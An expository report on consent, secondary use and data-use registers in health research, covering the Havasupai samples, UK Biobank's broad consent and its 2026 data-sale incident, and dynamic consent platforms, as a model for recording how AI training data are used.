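# Consent and data-use registers in health research as a model for recording AI training data

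## Consent, later uses of data, and how a model uses data

Secondary use is the use of data for a purpose other than the one they were first collected for. Medical research depends on it, since a blood sample from one study can serve many others that nobody can list when the blood is drawn. Over several decades, hospitals, universities and governments have developed ways to govern such uses. Some institutions ask the donor for permission, once or repeatedly, while others let a committee decide or allow people to object. Several now publish a data-use register, a public record of who uses which data, for what purpose and under what permission. Companies that train AI models face a similar problem, because they collect text, images and records long before they know everything a model will do.

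### The Havasupai samples

The Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people at the time of these events, live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon in Arizona. In 1989 a member asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University (ASU) who had worked with the tribe since 1963, to look into what seemed to be an epidemic of diabetes. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her the tribe would probably not be interested, but did not rule it out. According to the Arizona Court of Appeals in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), Markow almost immediately prepared a successful grant application to study schizophrenia in the tribe. Researchers drew blood from more than 200 people in the early 1990s. By November 1991 Markow had reported that tribe members differed too little genetically for genes to explain who had diabetes.

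Researchers at ASU and elsewhere went on using the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia to North America, the last of which contradicts the Havasupai belief that they originated in the canyon. *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents* (Drabiak-Syed, 2010) cites a count of 23 papers, articles and dissertations that used the blood, 15 of them on these subjects rather than on diabetes. The tribe found out in March 2003, when Carletta Tilousi, a member studying at ASU, attended a doctoral student's dissertation defence and asked about the donors' permission. Two months later the tribe banished the university's staff from its reservation.

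Tilousi and 51 other members sued in February 2004, and the tribe filed its own complaint in March, a week after offering to settle for $50 million. Mello and Wolf (2010) report in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* that ASU agreed on April 20, 2010, to pay $700,000 to 41 members. ASU also agreed to return the samples, provide scholarships and help find federal money for a clinic, according to Sterling (2011) in *Genetic Research among the Havasupai*.

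The written consent form gave the purpose of the research as "to study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". About 100 people signed it. Sterling notes that most of them had not finished high school and that English was a second language for many. The psychiatrist who collected the signatures in 1990 presented the research as a diabetes project, though by his own account he also named schizophrenia and depression as examples of complicated diseases. The researcher who took over in 1991 noticed that people disliked signing papers and asked only for oral consent, so later donors never saw the form's broader wording. He told them that the study concerned diabetes, and he believed it did.

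According to Drabiak-Syed, Markow said that the form allowed research on any disease or behavioural problem, and that written forms for the later donors had existed but must have gone missing when she moved to another university. A science writer who read the one-page form for PLOS's *HeLa, the Havasupai, and Informed Consent* (2013) found no mention of schizophrenia, but also thought the press had neglected Markow's side.

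On a fair reading, schizophrenia fits the wording of the form, but migration does not, because it is not a disorder. The form also gave ASU as the research site, but samples went to Stanford, the University of California, San Francisco and a commercial laboratory. The form was therefore much broader than the explanation that came with it, and the uses went beyond even the form. Most of the detail comes from a single investigation by the attorney Stephen Hart in 2003, under an agreement between the tribe and ASU. The appeals court also relied on that investigation. It read the facts in the donors' favour and ruled only on a procedural point about notice of the claims. The parties settled before a trial could test either side's reading.

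### Kinds of consent

Markow and the donors disagreed, in effect, about which kind of consent the donors had given. Research ethics distinguishes at least five.

| Kind | What the person agrees to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | One study, described in advance | A patient lets a hospital use her blood in a named study of diabetes genes. |
| Broad consent | Future, unspecified research of a described kind, under stated oversight | She lets the hospital use her blood in any cancer study that its ethics board approves. |
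| Tiered consent | The categories of research she picks from a menu when she signs | She ticks diabetes and heart disease and leaves mental illness and ancestry blank. |
| Meta consent | A rule for how researchers should ask her in future | She gives universities a standing yes and wants a fresh request whenever a company applies. |
| Dynamic consent | Uses she can see, accept or refuse over time through a digital platform | Her phone shows her a new kidney study, and she reads the description and declines. |

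The donors thought they had given specific consent. Markow read the form as giving something close to broad consent, but without a committee to check each new study against what the donors had agreed to. That check is a large part of the difference between broad consent and blanket consent, in which a person gives up any say in future uses.

Broad consent has a weakness when the data are health records, because the records keep growing after the donor agrees. Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove (2025), in *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*, imagine a healthy 25-year-old who gives a sample and permits access to all current and future records. Years later, those records may mention mental illness, drug use or domestic violence. The donor could withdraw, but few people remember what they signed a decade ago. Rothstein and colleagues would limit access to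 future identifiable records to a set period, such as five years, after which researchers would have to ask again. They expect the objections that some donors will be impossible to find and that others will refuse. They reply that failing to find a donor would do little harm, since researchers would keep the samples and older records and lose only newer information, and that donors have a right to refuse.

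### Three separate permissions

Consent comes from the person whose data is used. A researcher usually also needs ethics approval from a committee that weighs a study's risks against its benefits. In the United States, this committee is called an institutional review board (IRB). The third permission is a legal basis for processing, which is a ground that an organisation must have under data protection law to handle personal data.

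Each of these can exist without the others. The first Havasupai project that ASU's board approved was a schizophrenia study, but the people collecting the blood were talking about diabetes, so the researchers had ethics approval for a purpose that most donors had not heard of. Blood collection had also gone on for a whole summer before the board approved anything.

In Europe the word "consent" can refer to two of the three permissions, which causes confusion. A patient may sign a form to take part in a trial because research ethics requires it. The university may then process her data on a different legal basis, such as a task in the public interest. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, treats the two permissions separately. Its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), adopted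 in April 2026 as a draft for public consultation, list consent, legal obligation, public interest and legitimate interest as the main legal bases for research. The guidelines advise against relying on consent where there is doubt that people are free to refuse, as there may be with prisoners, pupils or the unemployed. Health and genetic data need a second justification, such as explicit consent or a specific national law.

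### Purpose limitation and Recital 33

Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, sets out a rule called purpose limitation. Organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Further processing for scientific research does not count as incompatible if it has suitable safeguards. With those safeguards, a hospital that collected records to treat patients can therefore use them for research without first showing that research is compatible with the original purpose.

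The exception settles only whether the purposes are compatible, so the organisation must still have a legal basis. If the original basis was consent and the new study goes beyond what people agreed to, the EDPB expects the organisation to ask for consent again or find another basis. The exception doesn't cover moving data from research to another purpose, which requires a compatibility test.

The activity has to be genuine research, too. The EDPB offers six indicators:

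- a methodical and systematic approach
- adherence to ethical standards
- verifiable and transparent results
- autonomous and independent researchers
- the objectives of the research
- the potential to add to scientific knowledge or apply it in new ways

One of its invented examples is a start-up that studies bias in generative AI with a university, under ethics review, and publishes the results. This counts as research, even though the company may also use the results commercially. A retailer's analysis of its customers to plan its marketing does not count as research.

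Under Recital 33 of the GDPR, people should be able to consent to "certain areas of scientific research", in keeping with recognised ethical standards, because researchers often cannot fully identify their purposes when they collect data. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a European law's binding articles, and they guide its interpretation. Europe's version of "broad consent" comes from this recital, although the phrase does not appear in the GDPR.

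The EDPB accepts consent to an area such as medical research on cancer or genetic research aimed at better treatments, but "scientific research" alone is too vague. A project may take an unexpected direction within the area. Before each project, the organisation should check that the project stays within the area and within what people would reasonably expect. If it does not, the organisation should ask them about that project separately. The EDPB calls these project-by-project requests dynamic consent, whether or not they are made through a digital platform.

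The EDPB also wants organisations to make up for the vagueness of broad consent. They should publish details of each project as it proceeds, for example on a web page, so that people can decide whether to withdraw. They should also consider setting an expiry date for the consent, or having an independent oversight body that includes a representative of the participants.

### Broad consent in the United States

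The American counterpart, the Common Rule, dates from 1991 and governs research on human subjects that federal agencies conduct or support. Institutions had used loosely worded "broad" consent forms for years. Under the old version of the rule, an IRB could find that an old form did not adequately describe a new study (Congressional Research Service, 2017). The researchers then had to contact people again for new consent, get a waiver, or remove the identifiers from the material.

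The revised rule of 2018 added broad consent as a formal option. *General requirements for informed consent* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018) limits broad consent to storing, maintaining and reusing identifiable information and identifiable biological samples. A broad consent form must describe in general terms the types of research that may follow, the information or samples involved, whether they might be shared, and what kinds of institutions and researchers might do the work, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). It must also state how long the material may be used, but Rothstein and colleagues point out that this period may be indefinite. Institutions that use broad consent get lighter oversight. A committee of HHS, the US health department, describes two new exemptions, one for storing material and one for the later research, that involve only limited IRB review.

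Institutions can often avoid seeking broad consent because two older routes remain open. The first is to remove the identifiers, after which American researchers may use samples and records without notice, consent or outside oversight. Rothstein and colleagues observe that this gives them a reason not to seek broad consent. The second is a waiver. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), an IRB may grant one if the research poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights and welfare, and the study would not be practicable without it. Asking for broad consent can even leave an institution worse off, since an IRB cannot waive consent for the identifiable data of a person who was asked and refused.

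### Pseudonymised and anonymous data

Pseudonymised data have codes in place of names and other direct identifiers, but somebody may still be able to trace them to a person, usually with a key that links the codes to names. The GDPR covers these data, at least in the hands of an organisation that has the key or could get it. Data are anonymous when nobody can reasonably trace them to a person, and the GDPR does not cover them. The EDPB asks researchers to use anonymous data if these will serve the purpose and, if not, to use pseudonymised data where possible.

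A code protects donors' identities only as well as its key is guarded. In the Havasupai case the code books were in Markow's office, and a doctoral student told Hart's investigation that he was free to consult them there. A long enough stretch of DNA can also identify a person without any key. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data: Lessons from the human genome diversity panel* makes this point and adds that a group can be harmed when samples keep a group label. The migration and inbreeding studies would have offended the Havasupai just as much if no individual donor had been traceable, because the samples were still labelled with the tribe's name.

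### One record in the life of a model

Suppose a woman with diabetes posts on a public patient forum about how a new medicine upsets her sleep. A company later uses her post to train a foundation model, a model that learns from broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A program can use the post directly, by reading it, or indirectly, by running weights that the post helped to set.

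The first stage is collection, in which a crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, saves the forum page. The developer strips out menus and advertisements, discards duplicates and scores the text for quality. It may mask the woman's name, although the details of her illness could still point to her. A careful developer also records where the post came from, on what terms, and what has happened to it since, which is called a provenance record. All of these operations use the post directly, even if the developer then deletes it without training on it.

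In pretraining, software cuts the post into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model tries to predict each token from the ones before it. The error on a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With the natural logarithm, a probability of 0.01 gives an error of about 4.6, and a probability of 0.5 an error of about 0.7. The software works out how a small change in each weight would alter the error, averages this over a large batch of texts, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

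new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error)

The post is one text among many millions or billions. The developer may run it through the model once or several times, and every pass is a direct use. The post has a small effect on the model's weights, which all the other texts also adjust, and the finished weights contain no separate entry for it. But models memorise some passages, especially ones that recur often in the training data, and can reproduce them word for word.

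Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as exemplary answers to medical questions, or on scores for the model's own answers. The woman's post is probably not in that set. If it isn't, fine-tuning uses the post only indirectly, by starting from weights that the post helped to shape. If somebody picks the post as a fine-tuning example for a health chatbot, that is a new direct use, for a narrower purpose than before.

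The developer can run the model as a service on its own computers or publish the weights for anyone to download. Either way, each answer to a user is an indirect use of the post. With published weights, other people can also copy and fine-tune the model without having a copy of the post, and the developer has no list of what they do with the model. The post is used directly again if a product searches the web to answer a question and gives the model the forum page along with the question.

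Then the developer trains a successor model. If it cleans its stored collection again and starts from random weights, the post goes through collection and pretraining a second time, and both stages use it directly. The developer may instead continue training from the old weights, or use the old model to generate training text for the new one. In either case, the post can still have some influence on the successor, even if the developer deleted it after training the first model.

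## UK Biobank: one broad consent and many new uses

UK Biobank is a charity that holds health data and biological samples from 500,000 people. They joined between 2006 and 2010, and each gave broad consent once. Since 2012 the charity has opened the data to tens of thousands of researchers around the world without going back to the volunteers about individual studies.

### What the volunteers agreed to

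Volunteers spent two or three hours at an assessment centre, where they answered questions about their health and gave blood, urine and saliva. They also pressed "I agree" beside seven statements on a touch screen and signed. In the statement that matters most for later uses in UK Biobank's *Consent Form* (2006), the volunteer permits access to her medical and other health-related records, and long-term storage and use of information about her "for health-related research purposes", even after she dies or loses mental capacity. In another, she gives the same permission for her blood and urine, and gives up all rights to the samples.

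UK Biobank's *Information Leaflet* (2010) told people that they could skip questions but could not allow some types of research and refuse others. Anyone who wanted that choice had to decline to take part. Users could include researchers abroad and companies looking for new treatments, but all would need scientific and ethics approval. Researchers would get no details that might identify a volunteer, and insurers and employers would not get "any individual's information, samples or test results".

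UK Biobank stated in its *Further Information Leaflet* (2009) that it was impossible to predict every use of the samples over the coming decades. Instead of a list of studies, the charity offered rules on access, an independent Ethics and Governance Council to monitor it, and the right to withdraw at any time.

UK Biobank asked participants for separate consent when it took new measurements, but not before new analyses of what it already held. When it invited them back for body scans, it asked them to sign a *Consent Form for the imaging assessment* (2014).

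### How UK Biobank judges a request

Genuine researchers from universities, charities, governments and companies anywhere may apply for access if they plan health-related research in the public interest. An oversight committee's report describes the procedure (UK Biobank, 2026). UK Biobank published the report in June 2026, after participants' data had appeared for sale.

An institution must show a record of health research and must not operate from a country under British, American or European Union sanctions. Staff check each researcher's background. In the application, researchers summarise the project, confirm that it serves the public interest and name the data they need. Ethox, an ethics centre at Oxford University, reviews applications, and its director attends access committee meetings. The committee can refer some cases to an Ethics Advisory Committee or a group of participants.

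The institution then signs a Material Transfer Agreement, a contract that normally runs for three years. It limits use of the data to the approved project, forbids the institution to sell the data or pass them on, and requires it to delete them at the end. The project does not need its own ethics approval, because one approval covers the whole resource. Institutions report every year, and UK Biobank compares their publications with their applications.

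UK Biobank's check of proposed research against participants' consent has become looser over time. At first, the charity released specific data to answer questions that researchers had stated in advance. In 2016–17, when participants' genetic data became available, the access committee began to accept exploratory projects with no fixed question. This suits genetics, where researchers often scan the whole genome without knowing what they will find. But it is far easier for a committee to judge whether a planned study of heart disease fits the words "health-related research" than whether an open-ended search does.

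### Can consent to unknown research be informed?

Informed consent is usually taken to mean that people understand what will be done, why, and at what risk, and then freely agree. The philosopher Vilhjálmur Árnason, writing in 2004 about a planned national health database in Iceland, argued that consent becomes less informed as it becomes more general. A UK Biobank volunteer in 2007 could not assess a study that had not been designed yet, possibly one from a company that did not exist yet. Critics conclude that she expressed trust or gave some weaker kind of permission, rather than informed consent. The details missing when she agreed may also be the ones she would have objected to, as they were for the Havasupai donors.

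Mark Sheehan, a philosopher at Oxford, takes the opposite view in *Can Broad Consent Be Informed Consent?* (2011). He argues that specific and broad consent are the same kind of consent, given to different choices. A person can consent to join a particular study or to let somebody else decide which studies to run. Someone who lets a friend order for her in a restaurant needs to know whether the friend remembers her nut allergy, but not which dish the friend will order. Likewise, a volunteer can be well informed about who will decide, by what rules and within what limits, without knowing which studies will be run.

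In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argue that no consent is fully specific, because every description of a procedure leaves something out. If they are right, critics of broad consent need to explain how much detail is enough and why broad consent provides too little.

Sheehan's argument seems right as far as it goes, but it moves most of the burden onto the overseers. The diner sees her plate before she eats, while a biobank participant may never hear of the study. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Taipei* (2016) accepts consent to multiple and indefinite uses only if people know, among other things, the purpose of the collection, the rules of access, how it protects privacy and who governs it. If those arrangements are what people agreed to, the organisation has at least four duties:

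- to keep the arrangements it described, or tell people when it changes them
- to read the limits as participants would reasonably have understood them
- to notice and stop uses that break the rules
- to let participants learn of the uses in time to leave

UK Biobank has done some of this, such as publishing a summary of every project. But it replaced the independent council promised in its leaflets with the Ethics Advisory Committee, which advises UK Biobank's own board. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues for the third duty, saying that review before access is not enough and that oversight of the data has to continue afterwards.

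### Four disputed uses

In November 2023 the Observer newspaper reported that UK Biobank had approved projects by firms that serve the insurance industry, including the consultancy ReMark International. In the years before its main recruitment, UK Biobank had said on its website that insurers would not get access even to anonymised data. It replied to the report that the leaflets and consent form had superseded that statement, and that it had given the firms only de-identified data for health research.

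The dispute is about what "any individual's information" means. In the leaflet, the phrase appears next to a promise to keep out the police, relatives and lawyers, who would want one person's file. This supports UK Biobank's reading, that the promise stops an insurer from looking up a customer. But a table with one row for each participant is also information about individuals, and people who fear insurers may fear better risk models as much as a leaked file. UK Biobank's reading fits the wording better than it fits what volunteers probably expected. According to its oversight committee, 31 people withdrew after the press coverage.

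**Race science.** In October 2024 the Guardian and the campaign group Hope Not Hate published undercover recordings of a network that promotes claims about racial differences in intelligence. Its members said they had obtained UK Biobank data. UK Biobank replied that it had found no evidence that they had participants' records, and that they might have meant summary statistics, which anyone can download.

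If that is right, the access committee had no application to refuse. UK Biobank had promised participants that researchers would publish their results, and it cannot choose who reads them. The oversight committee also acknowledges cases in which approved researchers used the data for purposes that would not count as health-related research, but does not say how many there were.

**Embryo screening.** The Guardian also reported in October 2024 that Heliospect Genomics, an American start-up, had used UK Biobank data to develop genetic predictions. The company offered couples in fertility treatment a way to rank their embryos by predicted IQ, which British clinics may not do. UK Biobank said the company's use appeared consistent with its access conditions.

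That may be true, because the conditions govern research on the data and barely cover products that a company builds from the findings. The leaflets had mentioned companies looking for new treatments. Some volunteers might accept screening embryos for a grave disease as prevention, but someone who gave blood in 2008 seems unlikely to have expected embryos to be ranked by IQ. This use does badly on a test of reasonable expectations, such as the one the EDPB applies to broad consent in Europe.

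**GP records.** General practitioners (GPs) hold the fullest account of most British patients' health. UK Biobank's consent form explicitly covers medical records, so the 2026 decision to add GP records to the resource fits the wording better than the other disputed uses do. Participants' consent had not been enough to get the records transferred, because GP practices are legally responsible for them and also had to be satisfied. Relations with GPs were already tense after NHS England, which runs the health service in England, allowed pandemic GP data to be used to train a generative model.

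UK Biobank responds to objections by saying that participants gave explicit permission. In 2025 it also agreed with NHS England and the government to withhold GP data from its research platform until it could check what researchers took out. *The consolidated list of unanswered questions for UK Biobank* (2026), by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, includes a claim that UK Biobank had received GP data earlier without a legal basis. The age of the permission is also a problem, because a volunteer who signed in 2007 has since had almost two decades of consultations, far more than the time limit proposed by Rothstein and colleagues would cover.

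### Data in public code repositories

Scientific journals encourage researchers to publish the code behind their results so that others can check it. Many researchers put it on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Some researchers working with UK Biobank uploaded participants' data along with their code, usually by accident.

UK Biobank says the problem grew during 2025. It reportedly sent GitHub 80 takedown notices between July and December that year, and in March 2026 it published a statement for participants. It also introduced mandatory training, daily automated scans and sanctions. It suspended access for a major American university because one researcher there had been careless.

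Taking down a page does not remove the copies that other people have made. Institutions also don't always know where to look for exposed data. In a House of Lords exchange recorded in Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026), Lord Tarassenko, a participant who had also led a UK Biobank study, pointed out that researchers change jobs and leave data on their personal GitHub pages. He wanted the charity to recruit privacy researchers to search for these pages.

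The data are pseudonymised, and UK Biobank stresses that they carried no names or addresses. Its oversight committee knows of no case in which anybody identified a participant without that person's help, but accepts that a determined person could do so by combining the data with other public information. The leaflet for volunteers gave a stronger assurance, that nobody could trace the data back to them. The committee wants outside research on how great the risk of identification is now, given recent AI models.

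### The April 2026 listings

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that participants' data were for sale on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned the charity, from about 100 sellers. Most offered either statistics that were already public or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer participants' data.

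One seller advertised records on all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes. Staff posed as a buyer, obtained screenshots and matched them to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's leader said a postgraduate had used a colleague's login to export the data. Staff traced another listing to Tongji Hospital, where the project leader blamed a temporary employee who had also used a registered researcher's account.

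The source of the remaining listing is less clear. A screenshot contained participant codes that UK Biobank had given to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which worked with the China-Japan Union Hospital. But when the Beijing project's leader obtained the seller's dataset, UK Biobank examined it and found that it belonged to a different project, at the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. The committee could not explain the mismatch. Ministers named Second Xiangya, Beijing Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union in Parliament. UK Biobank banned all three, and later Tongji.

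The sellers got around the main safeguard on UK Biobank's cloud system, the Research Analysis Platform, apparently by altering tables of participants' data and exporting them as if they were results. Since 2021 the platform had let researchers analyse data without downloading them. In August 2024 UK Biobank blocked downloads of nearly all the files it supplied there. Researchers could still download files they had made themselves, because they needed their results for publication, and nobody checked the contents first. The company that ran the platform looked for suspicious downloads only after they had happened.

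The platform therefore lacked a check on what leaves it, which is a defining part of a secure data environment. In March, before the listings came to light, medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) had criticised the apparent absence of output checks, and UK Biobank was seeking a supplier to build them.

Alibaba took the listings down, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. The evidence for this is weak, because the committee relied heavily on what the hospitals said and could verify little of it. A contractor working for UK Biobank obtained participants' data from one listing, so at least one seller could supply it.

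### The investigation and the promised controls

UK Biobank's board endorsed the oversight committee's report on 1 June 2026 and accepted its nine recommendations. They include a review of the access procedures, a dedicated security team, the removal of downloaded datasets, confirmed by audits, and a block on further downloads of participants' data. The committee also criticised the charity for responding too slowly. The full board heard about the listings a week after the email arrived, and many participants first learned of them from the news.

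The committee was not very independent. Its five members all held positions on UK Biobank's own committees, and its chair also led the committees on risk and on information governance. The charity's general counsel was both its secretary and one of the executives it interviewed. The committee did appoint an outside risk expert, who noted that without the tip-off UK Biobank might never have found out. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, is separately looking into whether a third party committed a crime.

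The plan for export controls has changed several times. In April the charity proposed daily monitoring of exports and a strict limit on file sizes, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*. It told researchers to expect the platform back in early May. By June the committee wanted the platform closed until staff or software could check every output. Rory Collins, the chief executive, then announced a compromise, set out in *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026). Researchers would return in phases from September but could not download any results at first. Manual checks with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and automated checks by early 2027.

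The platform did not reopen in September. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, it could reopen only after outside experts vouched for it, the public bodies that supply health records gave their approval, and each institution completed its training, reports and deletions. On 22 October Collins announced that a security firm had cleared the platform, but the government and the record suppliers had yet to agree, according to *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet Caixin. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a 16 December meeting, refers to a "staged reopening".

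Nearly 5,000 researchers use the platform each month, and UK Biobank estimates that manually checking everything they export would occupy about 80 full-time staff. It wants automated checks instead, but software that can distinguish genuine results from disguised participant data is hard to build. The committee's summary lists the system for early 2027, but its detailed timetable lists the part that makes the decisions for April to June. UK Biobank can't add GP records until the system is in place, because it needs output checks to get the required official certification.

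### The copies that remain

Broad consent gave science much of what its designers had hoped for. Around a decade after people joined, UK Biobank set out to sequence the whole genome of every participant, and it did not need to ask the half a million participants to sign new consent forms. Lord Tarassenko's team used exercise tests on about 100,000 participants to develop AI algorithms that detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. By mid-2024, more than 4,000 projects had received downloaded data.

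Asking every participant about each project would have been slow, and some could not have been reached. By 2026 about 57,000 participants had died, and UK Biobank had no working contact details for about 9,000 more. Just telling the rest about the listings by email and letter took ten days.

The same openness left copies of the data around the world. Downloading was the normal way to share research data in 2012, and UK Biobank relied on contracts to control what happened to the data afterwards. It allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data before the 2024 change, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted the data after their agreements ended. In April 2026, about 1,200 projects still legitimately held downloads, the last of them until April 2027. A model trained on the data could become another kind of copy, since the committee sees a reasonable prospect that someone could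 prompt the model to reproduce participants' records.

UK Biobank's strongest sanction is to cut off future access. This matters to a university with dozens of projects, but hardly to a temporary employee who has already left with a file. The hospitals blamed the exports on two people who were not registered with UK Biobank. Lord Vallance, the science minister, told the Lords that institutions would get no further access until they had proved that the data had been deleted. An institution can search its own servers, but it cannot confirm that a former student has no copy on a laptop.

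Participants have even less power over the copies. By 22 May, 158 of the about 425,000 people whom the charity had set out to contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing because of the listings. Most of the 158 asked for no further use of their data. UK Biobank can honour that request in its own systems and instruct approved researchers to comply, but it cannot make an unknown buyer delete a file.

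## Dynamic consent: asking participants again

UK Biobank asked its volunteers for broad consent once. Dynamic consent instead gives participants an online account where they can review and change their choices. Kaye, Whitley and colleagues argued in *Dynamic consent* (2015) that people who can refuse one kind of research may be less likely to leave a biobank altogether.

Three platforms are examples of dynamic consent. The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol study (CHRIS) has used it since 2011 with adults in a rural valley in northern Italy. The University of Oxford launched RUDY in 2014 for people with rare diseases. Australian Genomics, a research network, built CTRL for patients who have genomic tests.

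### From login to data release

Patients who join the Australian platform described in *‘CTRL’* (Haas, Teare and colleagues, 2021) have usually already signed a paper consent form at the hospital. The study team emails each patient a study number, which she uses to register and set a password. This is a weak identity check, since anyone who can read her email could register in her place. The developers say that later versions should have a stronger one.

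She then sees a three-minute video and works through four pages of questions. Two pages cover the genomic test and the research, and on the third she chooses which results she wants to receive. On the last page she chooses which kinds of organisation may reuse her samples and data, and for which kinds of research. The developers considered letting her combine the two, so that she could allow universities to study anything but companies to study only heart disease. They decided this grid would be too complicated. She can also answer "not sure", which counts as a no.

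The software stores her answers and copies the most important ones into the study's main database. Staff receive a daily email that lists new registrations and changed choices. They can also look up the full history of her choices, which serves as the audit trail for her side of the arrangement.

When another research group wants the data, an access committee reviews the project, and the study must exclude anyone whose choices don't allow it. CTRL's questions follow a standard set of codes for permitted uses, so software could in principle match participants' choices to projects. If the patient has asked for notices, she gets an email when her data go to a new project. She doesn't have to reply. She can log in and change her settings for later projects, but the study cannot retrieve data it has already shared. RUDY works in a similar way. When a participant changes her consent, the study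 stops releasing any affected data or samples but does not destroy them. The change does not affect data that the study has already anonymised (Javaid, Forestier-Zhang and colleagues, 2016, *The RUDY study platform*).

CHRIS participants first fill in the consent page at the study centre, with an assistant nearby. To take part, they must accept the basic terms, such as blood samples and storage in the biobank. They make five other choices: whether their data can be shared with research partners, whether their data can be shared through scientific databases, whether they can be contacted again, whether they receive individual results, and what happens to their data after death or incapacity. They can change these choices online or by telephone. Researchers can use participants' contact details to ask for new consent to an additional study.

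*Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data* (2026), a review of European law and technology, describes a more automated design. A person would prove who she is with the European Union's planned digital identity wallet, and the software would turn her choice into a structured, time-stamped record. Before each release of data, a program would check that the record is genuine, that she has not withdrawn and that the project has an official permit. It would then issue a digital token that allows the use, refuses it or attaches conditions. The secure data environment would check the token before any analysis and log everything the researchers did.

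The parts of this system exist at different stages of maturity, but nobody has connected them across Europe. Many health systems still record consent in PDF forms or free-text notes, which software cannot easily apply to a data request. Even in the full system, a withdrawal would mainly affect future uses, since some earlier uses cannot be undone.

### What participants did

*Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) reports that 13,393 people joined between 2011 and 2018 and that only 22 of them, about one in 600, changed a consent setting in that time. The most common change concerned whether to hear about medically relevant findings. At most nine people changed a choice about data sharing. Half of the changes came within 18 days of signing, so they look more like second thoughts about the form than reactions to years of research.

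When they first gave consent, more than 98% of CHRIS participants agreed to each kind of data sharing, and 86% let research continue after their death or incapacity. When the study later invited participants to two additional projects, 77% and 86% took part. These are very high rates for repeat requests, and the website probably explains only part of them. CHRIS also worked with local doctors, held public meetings and employed staff who spoke the valley's German dialect.

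Getting people to register was much harder with CTRL. *Evaluation of CTRL* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2023) followed its use in a study of 600 people with heart conditions and their families. Staff offered it to 226 people at recruitment, and 35 of them registered and stayed in the study. Staff later emailed 474 people, including 121 who had not taken up the first offer, and another 56 registered. In total, 15% of the cohort used the platform, and 78% of the users whose visits could be traced logged in only once. Nobody went back to change an answer between March 2020 and July 2022.

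Of the 91 users, 58 had asked for a notice every time their information went to new research. The team has since notified 50 of them, including five twice. None logged back in to change a permission or turn off the notices.

Haas and colleagues count this as evidence against consent fatigue, the weariness that comes from repeated contact and decisions. But one or two emails are too few to test for fatigue, and people who didn't respond may have approved of the new research or never opened the message. The low enrolment is also hard to interpret, because CTRL was an optional extra for people who had already signed a form, and most of them could ignore it without consequence. A study that made the platform its only route to consent would presumably get more registrations, though it might also recruit fewer participants.

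RUDY had registered 2,708 patients by April 2020 (Hamakawa, Kogetsu and colleagues, 2021, *The practice of active patient involvement in rare disease research using ICT*). But *The RUDY study* (Teare, Hogg and colleagues, 2017) calls its participants a "uniquely motivated group", because many have met doctors who had never seen their disease before. Enrolment depends on the setting even among such patients. The Japanese version, which had so far concentrated on involving patients in its design, gained 23 participants in two and a half years.

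Supporters also expect dynamic consent to reduce drop-out, but neither the CHRIS report nor the CTRL evaluation compared drop-out with and without a platform. CTRL's users did not differ from other patients in satisfaction, trust, regret or knowledge of genomics, though the groups were too small for this to be strong evidence.

Lay, Gasparini and colleagues (2025), in *A rapid review of the benefits and challenges of dynamic consent*, searched five databases for work published up to May 2023. Of the 1,611 papers they screened, 12 met their criteria. They identified 31 themes describing benefits, including trust, retention and lower costs, and eight describing challenges, chiefly fatigue and unequal access to technology. These are counts of themes in what the papers reported, so they don't show whether the benefits outweigh the challenges. Lay and colleagues did the review because it was unclear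 whether dynamic consent platforms were worth investing in, and 12 papers are too few to settle that question.

### What patients choose when they are offered broad consent

Most patients agree to broad consent if somebody explains it to them in person. *High Patient Willingness to Grant Broad Consent for Real-World Data Use* (Richter, Becker and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that gave a consent form to 390 consecutive outpatients at a German rheumatology clinic. The form covered analysis by AI and access by industry, and let patients accept or decline eight items separately. Three quarters signed, and one man withdrew after five months. Of the 291 whose consent still stood at the time of analysis, 78% had agreed to every item. The clinic must renew the consent after five years.

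The recorded reasons patients did not sign were lack of time, lack of interest in research and failure to bring the form back from home. None of those who refused at the clinic had read the form. Treating a missing form as either an objection or agreement would therefore misdescribe many of these patients.

High approval can also hide a distinction that patients would make if given the choice. One item on the German form covered universities and pharmaceutical companies together, and 97% of signers accepted it. CTRL listed them separately, and 82% of its users accepted universities but only 45% accepted the commercial sector. The two groups differ in country and illness, so the comparison is only suggestive.

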